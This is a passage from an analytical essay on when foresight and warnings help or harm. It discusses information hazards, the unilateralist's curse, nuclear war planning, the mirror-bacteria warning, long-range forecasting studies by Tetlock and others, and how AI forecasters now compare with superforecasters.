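3p > 2.4p + (1 − p)

so it has to be more than 62.5% confident in its rival. Information about the rival's intentions, which was worthless before, can now change its decision. As with the warning system and the precaution, the forecast becomes useful once there is an option that makes it worth having.

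The chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must also be more than 1, so with a penalty of 2 the inspectors must catch more than half of all cheats. Somebody must then be willing to impose the penalty. If a country would rather overlook a breach than bear the burden of punishing it, racing alone is worth 4 again.

Governments have sometimes resolved a deadlock over inspections by changing what they had to inspect. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They agreed instead to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests out of the treaty. This supports the view that societies need better options. It also supports the sceptics' view that knowledge is not what is missing, because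 President Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959 and the two governments took four years to adopt a version of it.

### Closing foresight units

A government can also choose to close the offices that supply its foresight. The United States closed two in 2025, although it later restored one in a smaller form.

The first was the Office of Net Assessment, which had studied long-term military trends since 1973. On 13 March 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to reassign the office's staff and cancel its contracts, according to a copy of his memo cited in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). His spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to match its strategic priorities (Bertuca, 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*). The department brought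 back a smaller version in October 2025, Defense One reports. However, the department's August 2026 list of senior officials still has Net Assessment under former and disestablished positions (Department of Defense, 2026), so the restored office may not have its old standing.

The closure can't have been mainly about money. According to Krepinevich's *Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust*, the office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, or around one dollar in every 40,000 that the Pentagon spends. Krepinevich, who once worked there, credits it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades in advance. A Pentagon spokesperson told Defense One at the time that the closure was one of several cuts to research without an immediate application to weapons. Most long-range foresight fits that description. James Baker, who had directed the office for a decade, joined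 the AI company Anthropic in 2026 to study how AI affects American institutions and competition with China.

The other closure came in August 2025, when ODNI abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which produced *Global Trends*, as part of a larger reduction. Axios reported that ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 and planned to keep about 1,300. Straight Arrow News quotes ODNI's complaint that the group had "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for". The opinion piece *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* defends the series, pointing out that earlier editions had identified a global pandemic as a possibility. In September 2026 ODNI still listed eliminating what it called politicized offices among its achievements.

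Politicians had closed such bodies before. The US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after 23 years, and Israel's parliament let its Commission for Future Generations lapse in 2006, after a single term. Both bodies advised legislators, who could get rid of them with little political backlash because few voters notice what a foresight unit does.

The American closures fit the sceptics' view that knowledge has little effect on people who don't want it, but they also suggest that foresight has some influence. If former officials are right that the climate material in *Global Trends* had become an obstacle to the administration's energy policy, then somebody thought the material might affect what people did.

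The closures also make the sceptics' argument weaker in the future. Governments can say that they already know enough about cheap drones partly because the Office of Net Assessment studied robotics in 2016. If they stop paying for this kind of work, they may know too little about whatever comes next.

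## The case that knowledge can raise the risk

The sceptics think the main drawback of foresight is wasted effort, but other critics worry that it can leave people in more danger than if they had known nothing. Good's theorem, which says that a rational person should never expect to lose by looking at free information, does not rule this out when other people are involved. Its proof assumes that she can ignore what she learns, do what she would have done anyway, and get the same result. She may not get the same result if others react to what she knows or learn it themselves.

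Information can do harm even when everybody wants the same thing. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, imagines hundreds of fans driving to a music festival who reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a vague memory that gives her a two-thirds chance of choosing the right road. If the first two cars turn the same way, the third driver should follow them even if she remembers the other road, and so should everyone behind her. The first two drivers have a one-in-nine chance of both being wrong, in which case every fan gets lost and there is no festival. If thick fog hid the cars ahead, each driver would rely on her own memory, and about two-thirds of the fans would arrive. Similarly, governments that copy each other's pandemic responses could all make the same mistake.

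### Warnings that reach attackers

Bostrom names about thirty kinds of information hazard, but only a few concern what an attacker could learn. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the design of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, since a capable group that knows a weapon is possible may work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when people draw notice to something already public. Anyone who wants to cause harm has many methods to choose from, and a society that discusses its worst vulnerabilities in public makes the effective ones easier to find.

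In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, sent a colleague a message about biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning that they were easy to make. The following month the two men started a weapons programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*.

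The message is unusually direct evidence of where attackers got an idea, since they rarely record this, but it is weaker evidence that silence would have been safer. Al-Zawahiri was also reading Western biomedical books, so he might have found the idea anyway. The programme led to no known attack. If Western officials exaggerated how easy such weapons are to make, their warnings might even have led al-Qaeda to waste time on them.

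A country can also arm its enemies through its own research. Bostrom considers a country whose weapons are already far better than anyone else's. It could invent even more powerful ones, but its rivals would eventually copy them. If the country can't keep its secrets for more than about one generation of weapons, faster research won't increase its lead. Both sides will just get more destructive weapons sooner. Such a country might be safer if it slowed its research.

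### News that ends cooperation

Information can do harm without helping an attacker. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) considers people who can trade with each other but can't change how much there is to trade. It shows that if they dislike risk, they would pay a knowledgeable outsider to wait until they have traded before announcing what will happen.

Suppose two farmers live in neighbouring valleys. They know that one valley will flood this year, and that both valleys are equally likely to flood. The farmer in the dry valley will harvest 160 and the other 40. They can agree in advance to split the total equally, so that each is sure of 100.

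Now suppose that a forecaster announces which valley will flood before the farmers have signed anything. The lucky farmer no longer has a selfish reason to share, so before the announcement each farmer faces an even chance of 160 or 40. If they measure utility by the logarithm of the harvest, as Drexler does for resources, this gamble is worth the same as a certain 80, because going from 80 to 160 gains as much as going from 80 to 40 loses. Sharing equally would have given each of them 100, so the forecast leaves each farmer worse off by the equivalent of 20, even though it is perfectly accurate and free.

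Hirshleifer adds that public news has a benefit if people can use it to change what they produce. If a warned farmer could gather some crops before the flood and save 62.5 instead of 40, the gamble between 160 and 62.5 would be worth as much as a certain 100, and the forecast would do no harm overall. If the farmer could save more than 62.5, the forecast would be worthwhile even though it ended the agreement.

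The farmers would do even better if they signed first and heard the forecast afterwards. They would then share 222.5 and get about 111 each. So one remedy for this kind of harm is to have people sign before they hear the forecast, instead of suppressing it. Governments could, for example, agree to share vaccines before any of them knows which country will develop one first, since a country that already has a vaccine has less reason to sign.

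Knowing when a relationship will end can also destroy cooperation. Two rivals may keep an arms agreement because whoever breaks it this year would lose the other's cooperation next year. If they learn which year will be the last, each has a reason to cheat in that year. Since both expect this, neither would lose any future cooperation by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Bostrom counts such cases as a hazard of lifting a shared veil of ignorance.

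### When fewer choices are better

Overlooking an option can't help a decision-maker unless other people react to what she is able to do, as they do in a conflict. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that someone can gain by giving up choices, provided the other side knows she has done so.

Suppose an army is defending a town with a river behind it. If the enemy attacks and the army retreats across the bridge, the enemy gains 5 and the army loses 5. If the army stays and fights, both lose 10. If the enemy doesn't attack, both get 0. The enemy knows that the army would rather retreat than fight, so he attacks. If the army burns the bridge beforehand, it has to fight if attacked, so the enemy stays away. Destroying an option raises the army's result from −5 to 0.

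Giving up information can work in the same way. Bostrom describes a game of chicken, in which two people drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can't tell when to swerve, so the other driver has to. This is dangerous because both drivers may try it, and then they would crash.

### Limited nuclear options

American officials argued for years about whether more options would make nuclear war less likely. The first comprehensive U.S. nuclear war plan, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. According to *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a full strike would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that the government expected to kill 54% of the Soviet population, 104 million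 people in China and 2.6 million in Poland. The head of the Marine Corps objected that the plan would strike every communist country on its list, including any that had stayed out of the war.

The Kennedy administration asked for more flexibility, but the next plan still consisted of enormous attacks, which one insider called "five choices for massive retaliation". President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger heard a briefing on the plan in January 1969 and thought no adversary would believe the threat. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) describes how Kissinger then spent five years pressing for smaller strike options. He feared that in a crisis a president with no smaller option would be paralysed, and that another country might take advantage.

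Schelling's argument about burning bridges doesn't show that the United States was safer with a single massive plan, because the plan didn't force a president to fight. He could still do nothing, and a Soviet leader who expected that had little to fear. The argument would apply only if a Soviet attack had triggered the massive strike automatically.

General Richard Yudkin of the US Air Force argued in 1969 that smaller strikes would make American promises to allies more credible. He accepted that using a few nuclear weapons would increase the pressure to use the rest, but he expected the pressure against an all-out attack to remain stronger, in Moscow as well as in Washington.

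Other officials doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war small. A Pentagon study found that American command centres weren't robust enough to direct a limited one. The head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, thought Soviet leaders probably wouldn't see an attack with more than a few missiles as limited. William Colby, the director of the CIA, warned that the Soviets might escalate through a misunderstanding. Members of Kissinger's own planning staff at the State Department worried that the new approach might weaken deterrence and make leaders too confident that they could control events.

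In January 1974, Nixon ordered the military to prepare a wide range of limited nuclear strikes. The scale of some of the ideas supports the doubters. *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (National Security Archive, 2015) describes a war game in which "limited use" meant 54 nuclear weapons, intended to signal resolve and so prevent a wider war. Later that year, the CIA judged that Soviet leaders were less likely to adopt limited strikes between continents than in a regional war.

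Both sides of this dispute could have been partly right. Suppose that, with only the massive plan, there is a 10% chance of a serious Soviet challenge over a decade, and that a president would carry out the plan in 2% of such challenges. The chance of all-out war is then 0.2%. Suppose that limited options are credible enough to halve the chance of a challenge to 5%, but that a president would use one in 20% of challenges. If q is the probability that a limited strike escalates, the chance of all-out war is

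5% × 20% × q = 1% × q

The new options reduce the danger of all-out war only if fewer than 20% of limited nuclear strikes would escalate to it. If half of them escalated, all-out war would be two and a half times as likely as before, even though deterrence had improved. There would also be a 1% chance of a limited nuclear strike, which could itself kill a great many people. These figures are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones with any confidence. No country has tried a limited nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed rival, so we can't use history to determine who was right.

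The option of striking first is easier to criticise. The American plans always allowed for an attack on Soviet forces if intelligence showed that the Soviet Union was about to launch its own. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018), this added to the risk of accidental war. Each side feared a first strike by the other, although Soviet doctrine never included one. An option like this can be dangerous even if nobody chooses it, because it gives the other side a reason to act hastily.

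### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

In the earlier example of two rivals with an inspection agreement, each country should hold back from a race only if it is more than 62.5% confident that the other will too. Suppose a respected institute tells both governments that each has a 50% chance of holding back. Both will race. If it had put the chance at 80%, both would have held back. Either outcome would seem to support the institute's forecast, so its track record wouldn't reveal that the forecast had caused the outcome.

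The physicist Joseph Rotblat shared a dangerous idea because he expected a race to build an atomic bomb. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount that in 1939 he realised a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which led to Britain's own project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

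Similar fears shaped the competition in long-range missiles. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By September 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken it in the number of long-range missiles. The Soviet government had other reasons to build missiles, so the American build-up may explain only part of the Soviet one. In both examples the original belief was mistaken, and accurate intelligence would have been the best remedy.

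Some testimony supports the claim that warnings about superintelligence encouraged people to build it. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger, had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in it, helping the AI company DeepMind get funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI the following year. In a 2015 email that later emerged in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

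This is decent evidence that the warnings influenced who entered the field, and perhaps when, but much weaker evidence that nobody would have built such systems otherwise. Altman may have enjoyed giving credit to a prominent critic of his work. Neural networks had been improving rapidly since 2012, and Google had commercial reasons to invest in them. The same warnings also persuaded people to work on making AI safe. To know whether the warnings did more harm than good, we would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had kept quiet.

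### When one release is enough

Keeping quiet is harder when many people know the same thing. Suppose that ten laboratories have made a discovery that would do more harm than good if it became public. All ten want what is best for the world, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in the example is reckless or selfish. The discovery becomes public because the most optimistic laboratory makes the decision for everyone.

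If the laboratories instead agreed to publish only if at least six of the ten were in favor, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about three in a million. This assumes their mistakes are independent. If they had all read the same misleading study, they might all be wrong together, and the chance would be 5% whether they voted or not.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the curse without a vote. A scientist can ask what it would mean if she were the only person in favour of publishing, since her decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of their model, the only person able to act should do so whenever she estimates that the benefits exceed the harms. If four people could each act, each should do so only if she estimates a net benefit at least about as large as the typical error in their estimates. Scientists can also defer to an institution or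 a shared procedure. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed it after a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

But people who act against the judgment of their group are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues doubt their own principle would have led to better outcomes in the past. They reply that people may remember the successes of those who acted against the group better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. They suspect that scientists are now much less deferential,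 which would make the curse matter more than it did.

The curse can also keep useful information from the public. If any one of ten officials can block a useful warning, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous, the public has about a 40% chance of never hearing it.

### What silence costs

Secrecy can keep information from the people who most need it. When Kissinger visited Strategic Air Command in 1970 to learn about the war plan, its commander reported that the briefing had deliberately left out certain aspects. Burr knows of no press mention of the plan before December 1973. For about twelve years, American voters had no chance to debate a plan that could have killed more than 200 million people. The planners counted blast damage but seriously underestimated the effects of mass fires, and independent experts had little chance to correct them.

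The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, made a similar argument in the late 1970s when they worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the explanation. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build one, but thought it more important to challenge the secrecy that let a small elite control nuclear policy. One can agree with them about secrecy and still think they chose badly, because voters can debate how many bombs their country should have, and what it should use them for, without knowing how to make one.

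Trying to keep something secret can also draw attention to it. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former intelligence officer. The book, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller. An adversary who notices a government trying to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is worth investigating.

Whether a public warning is worth its risks depends partly on whether anybody will act on it. Suppose that a deliberate attack has a 10% probability and would cost 1,000. If nobody mentions the danger, the expected loss is 100. A public warning would raise the probability of an attack to 12%, but would also tell the government about a precaution that costs 50 and removes 80% of the loss. If the government takes the precaution, the expected loss is

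50 + (12% × 200) = 74

If the government ignores the warning, the expected loss is 120. The warning is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the government will act on it is more than about 43%. This makes the sceptics' argument more troubling, because if governments seldom use what they learn, a public warning may mainly inform the attackers.

### What makes disclosure safer

A private warning to the government could avoid much of this problem. In the same example, if no attackers learned of the warning, the government could take the precaution and reduce the expected loss to 70. If the government did nothing, it would be no worse off than before. But a private warning works only if there are few enough defenders to keep it secret, and it gives voters no way to pressure a government that ignores it.

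The choice also depends on who can act first. If attackers could exploit a weakness immediately and defenders need two years to fix it, a public announcement creates two years of danger. If attackers would need ten years and defenders only five, an announcement may create no extra danger, as long as the defenders start work.

A team at Microsoft faced the first of these situations when it discovered that AI could help people get dangerous orders past the software that DNA manufacturers use for safety checks. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team informed manufacturers and government agencies in confidence and helped to improve the software before publishing its findings. The team also gave an independent biosecurity organisation control over access to the most sensitive material.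 Some risk remained despite this care, because the improved software still missed some dangerous orders.

Keeping a discovery secret gains little time if other people are about to make it too. Rotblat assumed in 1939, correctly, that other physicists were doing similar experiments. A few months of secrecy may only delay the defenders, so the case for secrecy is much stronger when the discoverer is years ahead of everyone else.

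It also helps if people can recommend a remedy without describing the threat in detail. A government can stockpile masks and improve ventilation in public buildings without revealing which disease worries it most. But some remedies are so specific that anyone who reads about them can guess the weakness they are meant to fix.

The recent warning about mirror bacteria did well by most of these standards. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but known life mostly uses the same form of each. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has created any, but scientists fear that immune systems might fail to recognise them and that the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them.

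In 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe, as KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* recounts. A 300-page technical review accompanied the warning, according to Madata's *Προειδοποίηση*. Microbiologist Vaughn Cooper, a co-author, called for people to stop work toward such bacteria and discuss how to govern the technology.

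The idea was already public; Focus.ua's *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея* dates the first warnings to 1992. Publicity could still have created an attention hazard, but attackers couldn't have used the idea quickly. PSM7's *Учені створюють нову форму життя, яка може загрожувати людству* reports that the United Nations' scientific advisers think mirror organisms are at least a decade away. Silence would also have become riskier over time. The biologist Sebastian Oehm told Roberts, in *Mirror Microbes*, that research with other purposes is gradually making mirror life easier to create. The people most likely to create it were probably well-meaning scientists, and a warning could persuade them to stop. The main remedy is not to build such bacteria, and scientists can recommend that without describing how to build them.

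The response so far has been encouraging. In 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass said nearly everyone agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea, and Focus.ua reports that scientists know of no group trying to do it. In July 2026 RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone anywhere from creating it, and specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss the problem. They don't want to ban all research on mirror molecules, some of which might make longer-lasting medicines. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* describes a proposed method of detecting mirror organisms by how their molecules affect light. Researchers haven't tested it yet, but they could develop it without making a mirror organism.

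The danger remains uncertain. British government advisers have pointed out that a mirror structure might help bacteria evade the immune system but also make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells. If the fears prove exaggerated, the warning will have prevented some useful research.

Near-unanimous agreement also may not last. If 200 laboratories eventually become able to create mirror bacteria, and each independently has a 1% chance of deciding to do so, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 87%. *The Economist* has proposed measures that don't depend on persuading every scientist, such as refusing to fund the work and monitoring orders for unusual biochemical components.

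## How far possible futures can be foreseen

A warning can be worth its cost and dangers only if the people who give it can see far enough ahead to be right reasonably often. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how far ahead people can predict events by collecting forecasts and comparing them with what happened.

### Months and years

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for the probability of political events, such as a change of leader or a recession, over the next few years. Experts forecasting in their own field struggled to beat either experts from other fields or a simple rule that events would keep happening about as often as before. They also became less accurate the further ahead they looked. Some reviewers overstated these results by concluding that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

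Tetlock scored a forecast by comparing the probability f with the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

(f − x)²

Forecasters call this the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament in which most questions had an answer within about a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, and called the most accurate 2% or so of their volunteers superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead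 as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. About eight extra months of foresight is useful to a diplomat, but less so to someone planning a city's sea walls.

### Decades

Few people have kept proper records of long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has studied them, points out that old ones are often too vague to score or depend on figures that nobody kept measuring reliably.

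Tetlock had put a few longer questions to his experts, without much hope that they could answer them. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, and also asked them about changes to national borders. The last answers came due in 2022, when Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, worked out the average Brier scores:

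| Forecast | Rule: nothing changes | Rule: true frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

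The "true frequency" rule gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of listed countries that did change. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the rule is hard to beat.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it much better than non-specialists over 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they assigned an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists assigned 52% and 13%. Specialists were also less prone to false alarms. When they put the probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

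Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Everyone's border forecasts beat the true-frequency rule by about a third at five years, but by only about an eighth at 25 years.

The study is encouraging but small. It includes only 15 proliferation specialists, who spent about a minute on each country, and their success depends on three cases: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that the good results came partly from easy questions and partly from unusually gifted forecasters. Still, the results count against the claim that nobody can foresee anything in world politics 25 years ahead.

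Forecasters could also have done better without knowing anything more about the world. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. Many people also misjudged how risk builds up. Someone who sees a 10% risk in every five-year period should put the risk over 25 years at

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Forecasters who started at 10% or more mostly raised their estimates by less than this. The same mistake could make a government complacent about a danger with a 1% chance of occurring each year, which has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a century.

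### Events that have never happened

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the probability that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. Proliferation specialists gave 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the other respondents gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, even though their knowledge and reasoning would have been the same.

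Twenty-five years without a nuclear war is weak evidence about whether the specialists were right. If the true risk had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would still have been 28%. Tetlock and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the world was lucky or the risk was a billion times smaller, because history happens only once.

Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The experts worked on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median forecasts for the period to 2100:

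| | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

A catastrophe here meant an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The groups differed most about AI. Their estimates were closest in percentage points on nuclear war, but even there the experts put the chance of extinction about seven times as high as the other group did (0.55% against 0.074%).

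Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can be scored only if humanity survives. In that case, the superforecasters' 1% will score better than the experts' 6%, but both groups considered survival very likely. Someone who had trusted them equally should therefore raise her confidence in the superforecasters only from 50% to about 51%.

For catastrophes that leave survivors, using a scoring rule other than the Brier score would help a little. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.998 if it happens, and one who gives it 1% gets 0.980, nearly the same score for a probability ten times as high. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, −ln f, which is 6.9 for the first forecaster and 4.6 for the second. It gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a catastrophe, but it still can't be used to determine which of two small probabilities was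 right when nothing happens.

The tournament gave people four months to persuade each other and offered money for doing so, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

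Some participants blamed the format. One said that replies to his written arguments often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts may also have been more worried than their colleagues to begin with, since 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has long been interested in existential risk.

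Estimates of extinction risk can also depend heavily on how one asks for them. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The format probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested how much less.

### What short-range results reveal

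The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than simple rules which assumed that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risk, so the results gave no reason to favour either the more worried or the less worried forecasters' predictions for 2100.

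Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was about 0.01 million.

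The institute now runs a standing panel on AI, which also seems to be underestimating progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute thinks recent results show that these forecasts are substantially too low. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did, but they now expect some milestones sooner. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030.

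Readers can also misunderstand such forecasts. For the panel's first report, experts predicted what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled a rapid-progress scenario. The report's wording made their answer, 23%, look like the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

### Forecasts by AI

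AI systems have become good forecasters. In a 2023 tournament, GPT-4 did no better than someone who answered 50% to every question. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the same month that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the institute's own test by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes that summary, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

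By July the institute had found that the best AI systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters on the test. On 5 September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and two other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, had cautioned that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict contests between people and machines.

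AI makes good short-range forecasts much cheaper. A team of superforecasters might need weeks and thousands of dollars for a question that an AI can answer in half an hour. But a forecasting tournament that lasts one season can't show whether AI can predict events further ahead than people can. Developers could in principle test 10-year forecasts without waiting 10 years, by giving an AI only old information and asking it about events that have since happened. They would have to make sure that the AI hadn't already learned the answers in training.

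AI is also less proven at answering the questions governments most need to ask. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which predict what will happen if somebody adopts a policy. When the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them, and researchers still thought it was behind the best superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead officials about a policy's effect. For example, it might correctly predict that many people will die in a city if the government evacuates it, because governments evacuate cities that are in danger. That doesn't show whether the evacuation itself would save lives, which is what an official needs to know.

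### Does anyone know what is best in the long run?

Some philosophers doubt that better forecasts could ever be enough. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves considers the effects of an act over the whole future. Helping a stranger across a road delays a few drivers, which may change which children they later conceive, and so who is alive for centuries afterwards. These effects could be far larger than the benefit to the stranger. Greaves doesn't find this case very troubling. The unknown effects cancel out in expectation, because there is no more reason to think that helping will lead to the birth of a tyrant than that not helping will.

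She is more worried about acts where people have real reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no good way to weigh them. A system for deflecting asteroids may be one example. It could save humanity from an impact, but the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that someone could also use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

Suppose that an act brings a benefit of 10 soon, and that its long-run effect is either +1,000 with probability p or −1,000. Its expected value is

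10 + 1,000 × (2p − 1)

which is positive if p is above 49.5%. If the most anyone can honestly say is that p lies somewhere between 40% and 60%, the expected value lies somewhere between −190 and +210. On one common view of such imprecise beliefs, a person should prefer an act only if it comes out better across the whole range, so here she has no reason either to do it or not to.

Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays in 2025 that unawareness makes this problem much worse. People can weigh only the consequences they have thought of, and most of those only in outline. He argues that they aren't justified in assuming the rest will balance out. He concludes that someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live may have no reason to favour one act over another, even when one of them seems to reduce existential risk.

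Defenders of ordinary decision theory answer that she should still settle on a best guess. She has to do something, and if her best guess is that p is 51%, she should act on it. DiGiovanni thinks that number would be arbitrary, since she could just as reasonably have said 49%, and the decision depends on the difference.

Another reply is that most effects fade. If each century brings a 50% chance that later events erase the difference an act has made, its expected effects total only two centuries' worth (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) develops a more careful model of this kind. Extinction is an exception because nothing later reverses it. Preventing it therefore has a more predictable long-run effect than most acts, although people can disagree about whether the long future this makes possible would be good.

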